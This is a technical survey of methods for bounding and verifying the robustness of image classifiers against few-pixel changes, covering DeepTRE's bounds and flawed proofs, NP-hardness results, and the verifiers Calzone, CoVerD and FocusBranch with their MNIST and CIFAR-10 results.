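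In the example, restoring A raises the score to 0.62 and brings back the label 4, so the program changes A again. Restoring B gives a score of 0.49 and the label stays 9, so B keeps its original value. Restoring C or D after that would bring back the label 4. Three changed pixels remain, and after the first round a(x) is either 2 or 3.

The second round tries all pairs. Suppose the lowest score for any pair is 0.57, for A and C together. No pair changes the label, so a(x) is at least 3. Since changing three pixels is already known to change the label, a(x) is exactly 3, and the program doesn't need to search the triples.

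The removal step does not guarantee the smallest possible set, because it can only take pixels out of the set that the accumulation built, and a completely different set might be smaller. For example, two pixels that each have little effect alone may change the label together, but the first round would rank both low. The second round tests that pair directly.

From the second round on, different subspaces can also contain the same pixel with different values. Ruan and colleagues' merging rule does not specify which value the pixel then takes. The upper bound is valid either way, but the choice may affect how tight it is.

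### The estimate after each round

The averages of the images' lower and upper bounds, l and u, enclose R. Ruan and colleagues report the interval as a pair of numbers:

- centre: (l + u)/2
- half-width: (u − l)/2

DeepTRE uses the centre as the current estimate and the half-width as its largest possible error. The paper's term for the half-width is "radius", but it is unrelated to the safe radius. The invented test set below has four images, and image 2 is the one from the example above.

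| | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Image 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 2 to 9 | 3 to 4 |
| Image 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 1.75 to 3.75 | 2.25 to 2.5 |
| Centre | 2.75 | 2.375 |
| Half-width | 1 | 0.125 |

No single pixel alters the label of image 4, but the accumulation found two that together do, so image 4 is finished after the first round. Image 3 causes most of the uncertainty in the first round because its interval is 7 pixels wide and contributes 7/8 of the half-width.

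The estimate, which is the centre of the interval between the bounds, can get worse as the computation continues, although Ruan and colleagues write that both the bounds and the estimates improve strictly. Suppose the true mean is 3 and the interval runs from 2 to 4, so that the centre is exactly correct. If the lower bound then rises to 2.8, the centre moves to 3.4, further from the truth. The guarantee still improves, because the half-width shrinks from 1 to 0.6. The centre is also not the most probable value, since the bounds contain no information about where in the interval the mean lies.

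The bounds can be tight enough for a decision before they converge. If the mean for one network lies between 2.25 and 2.5 and the mean for another lies between 2.6 and 4, the second has the higher mean, and further rounds cannot change that. Ruan and colleagues point out that the bounds for a single image also show whether changes of a given size can alter its label, unless that size lies between the bounds.

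DeepTRE was built to compute the mean distance, but its rounds also give other statistics. After round t, it has identified exactly which images have a distance of at most t, provided that the grid and the ranking have missed nothing. The share of such images is therefore exact, and so is every quantile that falls within it. The minimum, which is the worst case over the test set, is exact as soon as a change of t pixels alters any image's label, because no smaller change altered one. In the table, the minimum is known to be 1 after the first round, while the mean is still uncertain after the second.

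A user can stop DeepTRE at any time, but the lower bound for an image rises only after the program has gone through all of that image's subspaces for the current t. If the user stops the program halfway through an image's pixel pairs, the lower bound for that image is still the one computed from single pixels.

### Many images in one batch

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, such as a list (one index) or a table (two). DeepTRE puts the altered images of a round into a tensor with four indices, for the pixel, the grid point, the test image and the subspace. For 20 MNIST images, t = 1 and four grid values, there are 20 × 784 = 15,680 combinations of image and subspace, each with its own search for the lowest score. Each combination has four altered images, so the tensor holds 62,720 images of 784 pixels.

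The program rearranges ("unfolds") this tensor into a table with 784 rows and one column per altered image. The network processes all columns as one batch and returns a score for each. The program then "folds" the scores back into an array indexed by grid point, test image and subspace. For each image and subspace, it subtracts the lowest score over the grid points from the original score to get the sensitivity.

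Ruan and colleagues describe this as a single query to the network, but the network still has to process all 62,720 images in the batch. Batching saves time because the graphics processor (GPU) can process many images at once. In their tests, parallel computation made the method 38 times faster on an MNIST network and 93 times faster on a CIFAR-10 network.

Computing the upper bounds takes one more batch. For each test image, the batch contains the image with the first change in the ranking, the image with the first two changes, and so on. The program classifies the whole batch at once and, for each test image, picks the earliest version with a different label. Testing the versions one at a time would avoid the later evaluations, but the program would have to wait for each result before making the next change, which takes longer on a GPU than running the extra evaluations.

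A practical program has to process the altered images in batches, because storing them all at once soon takes too much memory. At t = 2, a single MNIST image has 4.9 million altered versions of 784 pixels each, or about 3.9 billion numbers. At four bytes per number, they take up 15.4 gigabytes, nearly all of the 16 gigabytes of main memory in the computer that Ruan and colleagues used for their convergence tests.

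Gao and colleagues reached this limit on their railway images, which have 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels. With two values per pixel, the original code needed a tensor of 15.1 billion numbers even at t = 1, and the GPU ran out of memory. Their version sends the altered images to the network in 224 batches of 33.7 million numbers, each 448 times smaller than the original tensor. Batching accounts for a factor of 224 and only slows the search. The other factor of 2 comes from trying one new value per pixel instead of two, which makes the search coarser and more likely to miss an adversarial example.

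Gao and colleagues also noticed that the code they started from analysed each test image independently and gave only local results, so they added the average. Processing images together saves time but doesn't change the result, since R is the mean of the separate distances.

### The cost of each further pixel

For an image with q pixels and g grid values per pixel, round t requires C(q, t) × gᵗ network evaluations, where C(q, t) is the number of ways to choose t pixels out of q. With four grid values, the search for the lowest scores costs:

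| Image size | t | Sets of pixels | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28 | 1 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 28 × 28 | 2 | 306,936 | 4,910,976 |
| 28 × 28 | 3 | 80,007,984 | 5,120,510,976 |
| 14 × 14 | 1 | 196 | 784 |
| 14 × 14 | 2 | 19,110 | 305,760 |
| 14 × 14 | 3 | 1,235,780 | 79,089,920 |

For a full-size MNIST image, the second round takes 1,566 times as many evaluations as the first, and the third takes about 1,043 times as many as the second. A faster GPU therefore shortens each round but rarely makes another one feasible. The number of test images matters much less, because the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to it. For 2,400 full-size images, the second round takes at most 11.8 billion evaluations, and fewer if some images were finished after the first round.

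Shrinking the images to 14 × 14 pixels reduces the computation in the third round by a factor of about 65. However, the results for the two sizes are not directly comparable. Three pixels make up 1.5% of a small image but 0.4% of a large one, and each pixel of the small image covers four times the area. The small images also need a separate network.

A finer grid greatly increases the computation in later rounds, but the first round remains manageable. Using ten values per pixel instead of four increases the third round for a full-size image from 5.1 billion to 80 billion evaluations. MNIST images are stored with only 256 brightness levels. If the permitted changes are limited to those levels, the first round could test every change to a single pixel, leaving no gaps between grid points. This would take 200,704 evaluations per image, far fewer than the second round with four values. Testing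 every change to a pair of pixels would take about 20 billion evaluations per image.

Ruan and colleagues calculate that running every round up to t = q would take about (1 + g)^q evaluations. For a 28 × 28 image and four values per pixel, that is 5⁷⁸⁴, or roughly 10⁵⁴⁸. The eventual convergence of the bounds is therefore useful in practice only for images whose labels change after very few pixels are altered, or whose upper bound happens to meet the lower bound early.

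Ruan and colleagues also suggest a faster variant that replaces the exhaustive search with random sampling and finds an adversarial example for an MNIST image in about 0.1 seconds. It still produces valid upper bounds but no lower bounds, because the sampling may miss a smaller change that alters the label. For their convergence tests, they kept the exhaustive search with four grid values and stopped after pairs for the 28 × 28 images and after triples for the 14 × 14 images.

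## What DeepTRE proved and what it measured

Ruan and colleagues support DeepTRE's bounds with four theorems, whose proofs appear in the 2018 version of their paper. According to these theorems, the grid search comes close to the true lowest score, the lower bounds are valid, the upper bounds never rise, and the bounds eventually meet. The grid theorem is correct, but it guarantees an unchanged label only under a condition that Ruan and colleagues did not check in their experiments. The proofs about the lower bounds, the upper bounds and convergence each contain a step that does not follow, but small changes fix all three.

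Ruan, Wu and colleagues released the code for *L0 TRE* (2019) with a folder for each experiment. The checks below concern the algorithm as the papers describe it, and the code may differ in detail.

### Between the grid points

DeepTRE tries only a few values for each pixel, so its lower bounds need a limit on how much the scores can change between those values. The Lipschitz constant provides one. For a function f, it is the smallest number K for which

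|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · ‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y.

If a score has a Lipschitz constant of 2 under L∞, it changes by at most 0.2 when no pixel changes by more than 0.1.

If every permitted pixel value lies within ε/2 of a tested value, then some tested point differs from x*, the point where the score is lowest, by at most ε/2 in each of the t altered pixels. The score at that tested point is at most Kε/2 above the true minimum if K is defined for L∞ distance, and at most K√t·ε/2 above it if K is defined for L2. The theorem gives no useful bound for L0, because even a tiny move from x* to the tested point can count as t altered pixels. Wu therefore restates it for distances that measure the size of the changes. DeepTRE can still use L0 to count altered pixels and L∞ to measure changes in their values within each chosen set.

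The tested values must also be in the right places. With a spacing of 0.25, the values 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 meet the condition. Wu's list for a black pixel, from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, also meets it because the original value 0 fills the remaining gap. For a white pixel, the same list would leave out black, the largest possible change.

An accurate minimum does not guarantee the label, because the label depends on the margin over the other classes. Let K₁ be the Lipschitz constant of the original label's score under L∞ and K₂ that of another class's score. Between any point and the nearest tested point, the margin changes by at most (K₁ + K₂)·ε/2. If the margin over every other class exceeds this amount at every tested point, the label cannot change between them. Wu proves a lemma of this kind for another tool, DeepGame, and the same argument works for DeepTRE once the t pixels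 are fixed.

Suppose both constants are 1 and the spacing is 0.25, so the margin must exceed 0.25. If the lowest tested margin is 0.30, the label stays the same for all values between those tested. If it is 0.10, the test is inconclusive, and settling the question would require a spacing below 0.10, or more than ten values per pixel.

The experiments used a spacing of 0.25 for the convergence tests, 0.3 for the comparison of architectures and 0.5 for the comparison of attacks. The published settings list no Lipschitz constants for the networks. When the scores are probabilities, the margin is at most 1, so a spacing of 0.25 can work only if K₁ + K₂ is below 8. Without the Lipschitz constants, the reported lower bounds cover only the pixel values that the program tested.

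Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, notes that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard and presents an anytime branch-and-bound method that gives lower and upper bounds on it for networks built from piecewise linear functions such as ReLU. For DeepTRE, only the upper bound would be a safe substitute for K, and a loose one would require a larger margin. Probabilities are not piecewise linear functions of the pixels, so one would apply the method to the network's raw outputs, which give the same labels.

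### The lower bound

Even an infinitely fine grid would not make the lower bounds safe. The published proof assumes that DeepTRE has declared all changes to l pixels safe although an adversarial example with at most l altered pixels exists. Those pixels belong to some set of l pixels whose largest drop in confidence is at least as large as the drop at the adversarial example. The largest drop for the top-ranked set is at least as large as that. The proof then concludes that the top-ranked image must also have a different label, which contradicts the program's check.

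That inference fails with three or more labels. In the earlier example, the original label wins with 0.40 when its two rivals have 0.30 each, but loses with 0.45 when one rival has 0.55. Wu's thesis repeats the inference, arguing that if the most sensitive set of pixels cannot alter the label, no other set can.

When the scores are probabilities, the lowest score found for the original label shows whether the check is reliable. If it is above 0.5, the other labels together have less than 0.5 at every tested point, so none of them can have the highest score. If it is below 1/m, where m is the number of labels, some other label must have a higher score, and the program detects the change. The check can therefore fail only if the lowest score lies between 1/m and 0.5, a range that runs from 0.1 to 0.5 for the ten MNIST digits and is empty for two labels.

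The repair mentioned earlier, ranking by the smallest margin over any rival, puts the image with the altered label first in the example, where the margins are 0.10 and −0.10. It needs no extra network evaluations, because each evaluation already returns all the scores. The grid condition also requires the smallest margin, so the same calculation works for both repairs.

### The upper bound

Ruan and colleagues claim that the upper bound never rises from one round to the next. In their proof, they compare two sets of pixels and infer from the larger drop in confidence that fewer pixels need to change. This does not follow, because the number of pixels depends on how many sets the program has to combine, and a set with a large effect on its own may combine badly with the others.

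In an invented example with two labels, the original label has a score of 0.90, and the prediction changes once that score falls below 0.5. Pixels A, B and C have the largest individual effects. Pixels D and E have little effect separately but a large effect together, as do F and G.

| Round | Changed pixels | Score for the original label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.74 |
| 1 | A, B | 0.62 |
| 1 | A, B, C | 0.48 |
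| 2 | D, E | 0.55 |
| 2 | D, E, F, G | 0.45 |

The first round gives an upper bound of 3. In the second round, the two top-ranked pairs are D with E and F with G. Neither pair alters the label alone, so the program combines them and changes all four pixels. If changing any one of the four back restores the original label, the removal step cannot drop any of them, and the upper bound rises from 3 to 4.

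The proof also relies on the removal step to recover the smaller set from the previous round. This is possible only if the new set contains the old one, but here the new set D, E, F, G contains none of A, B and C.

The program can fix this by keeping the smallest upper bound found so far. An adversarial example from the first round remains valid in later rounds, so the program can ignore the four-pixel result. The upper bound then never rises, but it can stay the same for several rounds, so the paper's claim of strict improvement is still false for upper bounds. With the repaired check, the lower bound rises by one pixel per round for every unfinished image, so the interval for the whole test set narrows in every round until all images are finished.

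### Convergence

To show that the interval eventually shrinks to zero, Ruan and colleagues let the lower bound rise to n, the total number of pixels, where it meets the upper bound, which cannot exceed n. But the lower bound could reach n only if no change to any number of pixels altered the label, which means the network would give every image the same label.

A correct argument is just as short. If an image's smallest adversarial distance is a, an exact search finds no label change in rounds 1 to a − 1 and finds one in round a, so both bounds then equal a. The search must reach round a because a is at most n for any image whose label can change.

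The theorem also gives the wrong limit for the upper bounds. It uses the maximum safe radius instead of the smallest adversarial distance, which differs by one pixel.

### How hard the exact problem is

Ruan and colleagues state that finding the safe radius under L0 is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no fast algorithm exists for such a problem.

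The published proof only counts the steps that a grid search takes, which come to about (1 + 1/ε)ⁿ. This count does not show that the problem is hard, because a faster algorithm may exist. For example, sorting a list by trying every possible order takes an enormous number of steps, but much faster sorting algorithms exist.

The paper uses the same count to argue that L0 is harder than L1 or L2, for which a grid search takes (1/ε)ⁿ evaluations. The L0 count is larger only because it includes each pixel's original value as an extra option.

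A proof of NP-hardness has to translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, do this for ReLU networks whose inputs are all 0 or 1. They prove that it is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP, to decide whether changing at most k inputs can alter the network's output. The problem is in NP because running the network once is enough to check any proposed change. To prove hardness, they translate the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether, given points joined by lines, some set of at most k points includes at least one end of every line.

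A small network shows how such a translation can work. It has one input per point and one ReLU unit per line. For a line between points u and v, the unit computes

max(0, 1 − xᵤ − xᵥ),

which is 1 if both inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. The network gives label 1 if the sum of all units is below 0.5, and label 0 otherwise. With every input at 0, each unit outputs 1 and the label is 0. To alter it, one has to set inputs to 1 until every line has a chosen end. The smallest adversarial distance is therefore the size of the smallest vertex cover. For three points joined in a triangle it is 2, because any single point leaves the opposite line uncovered.

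In this network, the result also holds when pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, as DeepTRE allows. Raising an input never raises the sum, so an attacker can do no better than set every altered input to 1. A fast way to compute the smallest adversarial distance under L0 would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly, so the problem is NP-hard after all.

The difficulty comes from the hidden units. Barceló and colleagues show that a classifier with no hidden layer is easy to analyse, because one can rank the inputs by how far flipping each would push the score towards the other label, then flip them in that order. DeepTRE's first round accumulates changes in the same way, so its upper bound would be exact for such a classifier with 0-or-1 inputs.

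*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximating the smallest adversarial distance to within a guaranteed factor is hard. The proof uses set cover, the problem of covering n elements with as few of the given sets as possible. No fast algorithm can guarantee a cover within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest one unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

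After choosing which pixels to change, DeepTRE must also find the worst values for them. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) shows, following earlier work by Katz and colleagues, that finding the worst input within given limits on each component is NP-hard for ReLU networks. DeepTRE keeps this search manageable by varying only one, two or three pixels at a time.

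All of these results concern worst-case networks. A trained network may be easier, so the experiments are still informative about how quickly the bounds approach each other in practice.

### Convergence on MNIST

Ruan and colleagues tested convergence with two MNIST networks on a laptop. The network for 14 × 14 images classified 98.73% of the test images correctly, and the one for full-size images 99.16%. The program ran up to three rounds on 5,300 of the small images and two rounds on 2,400 of the full-size ones.

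For the small images, the estimated mean was 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 at the end, a difference of about 6%. The first round took less than 0.1 seconds per image. Ruan and colleagues conclude that a calculation that takes very little compute can approximate the answer to a hard problem well. But a user who stopped after the first round would not have known that the estimate was so close, because the only guarantee on its error at that point was the half-width of the interval.

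They also followed one image for which the first upper bound was very high, at 27 pixels. Wu's thesis gives the lower bounds as well:

| | Published bounds | Full width | Half-width | Smallest adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 to 27 | 26 | 13 | 2 to 27 |
| Round 2 | 2 to 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Round 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Both versions of the paper report that the "radius" of the interval fell from 26 to 1. These figures appear to be full widths. The paper defines the radius as half the width, so the radius fell from 13 to 0.5.

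The last column shows that the third round was unnecessary if the search missed nothing. The published lower bound of 2 means that no change to two pixels alters the label, so the smallest adversarial distance is at least 3. The second round had already found an attack that changes three pixels, so searching all triples could not find a smaller one.

If the program treated the other images in the same way, the estimate after the first round was too low. Each unfinished image would have had a lower bound one pixel below what the search had established, which would lower the estimated mean by half the fraction of images that were unfinished. The corrected estimate would be between 1.97 and 2.47, so the original estimate's agreement with the final 2.1 may partly result from this convention.

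Ruan and colleagues report tight bounds for most of the 2,400 full-size images, even though the network has tens of thousands of hidden units. Wu notes a higher mean than for the small images and suggests that training on the original images made the network more robust. The larger pixels of the small images could also explain the difference.

Either way, the distances are short by human standards. Ruan and colleagues cite an experiment with 349 people, nearly all of whom still recognised images when less than 5.61% of the pixels were distorted. In a full-size MNIST image, 5.61% is 44 pixels.

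### Attacks and test cases

The upper-bound search also works as an attack on its own. Ruan and colleagues compared it with five other L0 attacks on 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They ran only the first round of the search and tried two values per pixel. On CIFAR-10, the search altered 2.62 pixels on average, the fewest of the six methods. On MNIST, it altered fewer pixels than three of the attacks (JSMA, DLV and SafeCV) and about as many as the other two (C&W and DeepGame). The MNIST result therefore doesn't support the claim in the 2018 version that the method dominates all existing approaches for L0.

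DeepTRE was also faster. On MNIST, it was about 18 times faster than JSMA and 100 times faster than C&W. It was 357 times faster than SafeCV and 1,050 times faster than DLV, and Wu adds that it was 23 times faster than DeepGame. These comparisons depend on the settings of the other attacks. C&W, for instance, ran for at most 100 iterations, and a longer run might have found smaller changes while taking more time.

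These results don't depend on the faulty proofs, but they also provide no evidence about the lower bounds.

In another experiment, Ruan and colleagues adapted the search to generate test inputs that together activate as many hidden units as possible. The share of units activated at least once is called neuron coverage, and it measures how much of the network the tests exercise rather than how robust the network is. For each unit that no existing test activates, the program looks for the nearest input that does. (The printed condition reverses this, so that the original input activates the unit and the new one does not.) DeepTRE reached 98.95% coverage on MNIST and 98.63% on CIFAR-10, compared with 97.60% and 84.98% for DeepConcolic, another test generator. A third tool, DeepXplore, reached between 77% and 84% on the two datasets.

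### Seven architectures and two opposite readings

Ruan and colleagues also used DeepTRE to find which network designs are more robust. They trained seven MNIST networks, DNN-1 to DNN-7, with one to four convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image). All seven reached 100% accuracy on the training images and between 97.75% and 99.41% on the test images. They then ran DeepTRE for two rounds on 1,000 test images.

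Wu's thesis describes what appears to be the same experiment, with the same seven accuracies and number of images, but draws opposite conclusions about two design choices. One is batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using statistics from batches of training images.

| Comparison | Ruan and colleagues | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| DNN-3 adds batch normalisation to DNN-2 | DNN-3 is more robust | DNN-3 is less robust |
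| DNN-6 adds a convolutional layer to DNN-5 | DNN-6 is much less robust | DNN-6 is more robust |
| DNN-7 is the deepest network | Less robust than DNN-1 and DNN-3 | Less robust than DNN-2 and DNN-6 |

The two accounts differ on which network has the higher mean. Unless the two sets of runs differed in some unreported way, at least one account is wrong. The experiment therefore can't support a recommendation about batch normalisation or convolutional layers.

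The experiment's design would limit such recommendations anyway. Each architecture had only one trained network, and networks with the same architecture can differ in robustness because training starts from random values. Some comparisons also change several things at once. DNN-7 has one more convolutional layer than DNN-6, but also two more batch normalisation steps, an extra dropout layer (which randomly switches off units during training) and a larger fully connected layer.

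In both accounts, accuracy is a poor guide to robustness, because DNN-7 has the highest test accuracy but is not the most robust network. This conclusion needs only one counterexample, so it is better supported than the claims about particular layers, but it also relies on the disputed measurements.

### One ImageNet photograph

The largest networks in the experiments were the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet50 and ResNet101, all trained on ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs. Ruan and colleagues ran only the first round on these networks. They tested 20 randomly chosen images but charted the bounds for only one, a photograph of a kit fox.

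For AlexNet, no tested change to a single pixel altered the label but a two-pixel attack did, so the paper correctly infers a robustness of exactly 2. The same inference should have been made for the small MNIST image above after its second round.

VGG-16 ranked as the most robust, with a figure of 15. Wu explains that the figures are midpoints between the lower and upper bounds. For VGG-16, the first round had shown only that changing one pixel does not change the classification, so the smallest adversarial distance could be anywhere from 2 to about 28. The same lower bound of 2 applies to VGG-19 and both ResNets.

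Ruan and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the deeper network in each family is less robust, because VGG-19 scored below VGG-16 and ResNet101 below ResNet50. Since all four lower bounds are equal, this ranking depends entirely on how few pixels the attack needed to change. Another round could reverse the ranking, even for this photograph. Wu concludes more cautiously that greater depth does not necessarily make a network more robust, but this also assumes that the midpoints rank the networks correctly.

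Even exact distances for the fox would not give a network's mean distance over a test set, or the share of images whose classification a small change can alter. Distances can also vary widely between images, which one image cannot show. On the small MNIST images, the first upper bound for one image was 27 pixels, while the estimated mean was about 2. A network that does best on the fox could do worst on another photograph. The ImageNet experiment does show that the first round can run on networks of this size and occasionally determine an image's distance without further rounds.

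## FocusBranch: exact verification against few-pixel changes

FocusBranch is a program that decides whether changing at most t pixels of an image can alter its label. Deng and colleagues presented it in November 2026. It covers every permitted value of each pixel, whereas DeepTRE tries only a grid of values. Each run checks one image at one pixel budget t, and repeated runs with growing budgets give bounds for a whole test set.

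The main obstacle is again the number of pixel sets. A 28 × 28 image has 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, and a program that checked them one by one, at a million per second, would need 28 days.

### Covering designs

If the label survives every change to pixels 1, 2 and 3, including changes to all three at once, it also survives every change to any two of them. One proof for the triple therefore settles three pairs. For an image with only seven pixels, seven triples settle all 21 pairs:

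{1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {1, 6, 7}, {2, 4, 6}, {2, 5, 7}, {3, 4, 7}, {3, 5, 6}

Every pair lies in one of these triples, so the triples form a covering design. Gordon, Kuperberg and Patashnik (1995), in *New constructions for covering designs*, define such a design as a family of k-element sets, called blocks, chosen from v elements so that every set of t elements lies in at least one block. In the example, v is 7, k is 3 and t is 2.

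Larger blocks greatly reduce the number of proofs. Dividing the number of five-pixel sets in a 784-pixel image by the number in one block gives a minimum for the number of blocks:

| Pixels per block | Five-pixel sets in a block | Minimum number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2,118,760 | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75,287,520 | 32,400 |

Actual designs usually need more blocks because some five-pixel sets lie in several of them. The online database *Covering Designs* only lists designs with up to 100 elements and blocks of up to 25, so a verifier cannot use it to find a design for a 784-pixel image.

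### Calzone and CoVerD

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen introduced the verifier Calzone in 2023. For each block of a covering design, it uses an existing verifier, GPUPoly, to check whether the label stays the same when the pixels in the block take any values and the others stay fixed. If every block passes, the image is robust to every change of t pixels.

This test is stricter than necessary. With blocks of 50 pixels and a budget of five, it requires the label to stay the same even if all 50 pixels change at once, so a block can fail even though the image is robust. Calzone covers a failed block with smaller blocks and tests those, continuing if necessary down to blocks of exactly t pixels. If a block of t pixels fails, Calzone passes it to an integer-programming solver. The solver represents the state of each ReLU unit as a binary variable, so it can search for an adversarial example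 without approximating the network.

Larger blocks require fewer tests but fail more often. Calzone therefore tests a sample of blocks of each size, estimates how often they pass and how long each test takes, and calculates which sequence of sizes should take the least time.

Its successor CoVerD, introduced in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), allows blocks of different sizes within one design. For example, deleting pixel 7 from the design above shrinks three of the triples to pairs, but the seven blocks still cover every pair of the remaining six pixels. CoVerD chooses between designs by predicting how many blocks of each size they would contain. Even so, it sometimes calls GPUPoly about a million times.

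### Counting only the changes that the budget allows

*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) made the test less strict by allowing at most t pixels to change in each block.

GPUPoly encloses each ReLU unit between straight lines, which gives a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds the true margin. This function is easy to minimize because each pixel contributes to it separately. The minimum includes the largest possible reduction from every pixel in the block if all of them may change, but only the t largest of these reductions if only t pixels may change.

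In the paper's example, three inputs range from −1 to 1 and start at −0.3, 0 and 0.65. The function 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃ starts at 3.95, and changing the inputs can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. Changing all three gives a minimum of −12, while changing at most two gives −10.6. The lower bound on the output of the example's small network rises from −1 to 0.05, which proves that the output never becomes negative.

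The permitted changes do not form a convex region, so a straight line between two permitted images can pass through images that are not permitted. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the smallest convex region that contains them. They also tried a simpler region, which has nearly the same volume when there are many pixels. But its bound in the example is only −19.15, because it counts the largest reduction twice. With budgets of five or six pixels, the simpler region proved fewer blocks robust than the original test did, so a region's volume does not reliably indicate how tight its bounds are.

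Splitting is still needed even with better bounds. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen applied their bounds to whole images, allowing one pixel to change, they verified 94 of 97 robust images for a fully connected MNIST network. They verified none of 94 for a large convolutional MNIST network, and none for the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The new bounds were much more useful within CoVerD's blocks, because they allowed larger blocks to pass the test. This made CoVerD between 1.24 and 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks.

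An earlier program, auto_LiRPA, also adds up the t largest reductions, but over the whole image. Deng and colleagues found that it certified some images as robust despite known adversarial examples. The method is sound, but the code assumes that all inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the program is unsound for the networks that take rescaled inputs.

### Focus pixels and levels

Each FocusBranch node has a set S of focus pixels and a level l. The node covers every change that alters at most t pixels, at most t − l of them outside S.

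Deng and colleagues give an example with eight pixels, a budget of four, a set S of focus pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, and level 2. The node covers a change to pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only 5 and 6 lie outside S, but not a change to pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because 2, 4 and 5 all lie outside S.

At level t, every changed pixel must lie in S, so the node is one of CoVerD's blocks. Lower levels allow some changed pixels to lie outside S, so one node covers far more sets. In a 784-pixel image with a budget of five, a node with two focus pixels and level 2 covers every five-pixel set that contains both, or about 79 million sets. Verifying the nodes for all 306,936 pairs would therefore verify all 2.4 × 10¹² sets, provided that the bounds are tight enough.

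To bound a node, FocusBranch takes the l largest reductions from the focus pixels and then the t − l largest from all remaining pixels. Suppose that in the eight-pixel example the margin is at least 26 minus the reductions from the changed pixels, with these invented values:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reduction | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

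If any four pixels may change, the worst choice is pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6. They lower the bound by 28, from 26 to −2, which is inconclusive. For the node, FocusBranch first takes pixels 7 and 1 from the focus set and then pixels 2 and 4. These four pixels lower the bound by only 24, so the margin is at least 2 and the node is safe.

FocusBranch also recalculates the range of values each ReLU unit can receive within the node. A smaller node gives narrower ranges, so the straight lines fit the units more closely.

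### Splitting a node

If the bound does not settle a node, FocusBranch splits it into smaller nodes that together cover the same changes. It has two ways to do this:

- Shrinking the focus set: if there are more focus pixels than the level, FocusBranch keeps the level and uses a covering design to replace S with smaller sets. At level 2, {1, 3, 7, 8} becomes {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, which together contain every pair.
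- Adding a pixel: if the number of focus pixels equals the level, FocusBranch adds one pixel and raises the level by one. In the eight-pixel image, {1, 3} at level 2 becomes six nodes at level 3, one for each other pixel.

Adding pixels could produce the same node several times, since {1, 3, 5} can come from {1, 3}, {1, 5} or {3, 5}. FocusBranch creates it at most once and skips it if any of those pairs is already proved safe, because that pair's node covers every change in {1, 3, 5}.

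A node with t focus pixels and level t cannot be split further. If its bound is still inconclusive, the integer-programming solver decides.

Before the search, FocusBranch samples nodes of different sizes at every level. It estimates how many nodes the bounds would settle and how long that would take, then chooses the starting level and set sizes with the shortest predicted time. For most fully connected networks it usually started below level t, but for convolutional networks it almost always started at level t. Deng and colleagues explain that a value in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of pixels. Even one freely chosen pixel can therefore have a large share of the possible effect, so lower levels give loose bounds.

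With a budget of five, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 images on one fully connected network. It verified 56 when it could only shrink focus sets and 49 when it could only add pixels.

### The soundness and completeness theorems

Deng and colleagues prove two theorems about FocusBranch:

- Soundness: if the integer-programming solver is sound and FocusBranch returns "verified", no change to at most t pixels alters the label.
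- Completeness: if the solver is sound and complete and no such change exists, FocusBranch returns "verified".

The method is sound because the starting node covers every permitted change and each split preserves that coverage. A node is therefore safe if all the smaller nodes split from it are safe. The method is also complete. Each split either shrinks the focus set or raises the level, so splitting ends after finitely many steps, and the solver then decides whatever remains.

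The completeness theorem covers only robust images, but FocusBranch also returns an adversarial example whenever one exists. It always finishes, and because it is sound, it cannot return "verified" for an image that has an adversarial example.

These guarantees assume unlimited time and exact arithmetic. In the experiments, each run had a time limit of 30 minutes, or 60 for the largest network, so it could end without an answer. The condition on the solver matters less in practice, because only 206 of the 2,799 successful verifications (7.4%) used the solver, and the rest relied on the bounds alone.

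### Results up to six pixels

Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks, six fully connected and seven convolutional. They used 100 images per network, except for the largest network and the only CIFAR-10 network, which they tested on ten images each and only with a budget of three. The strongest competitor was CoVerD with the tighter bounds of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen. Summed over the networks, the results were:

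| Pixel budget | Candidate instances | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by improved CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 (99.8%) | 950 (99.6%) |
| 4 | 849 | 839 (98.8%) | 782 (92.1%) |
| 5 | 740 | 641 (86.6%) | 375 (50.7%) |
| 6 | 646 | 367 (56.8%) | 131 (20.3%) |

At five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidates on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, compared with 42.5% and 61.4% for the improved CoVerD. The original CoVerD verified only 100 of the 740 candidates. Across all four budgets, an integer-programming solver alone verified 1,245 cases on the fully connected networks, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch. The solver verified none on the convolutional networks.

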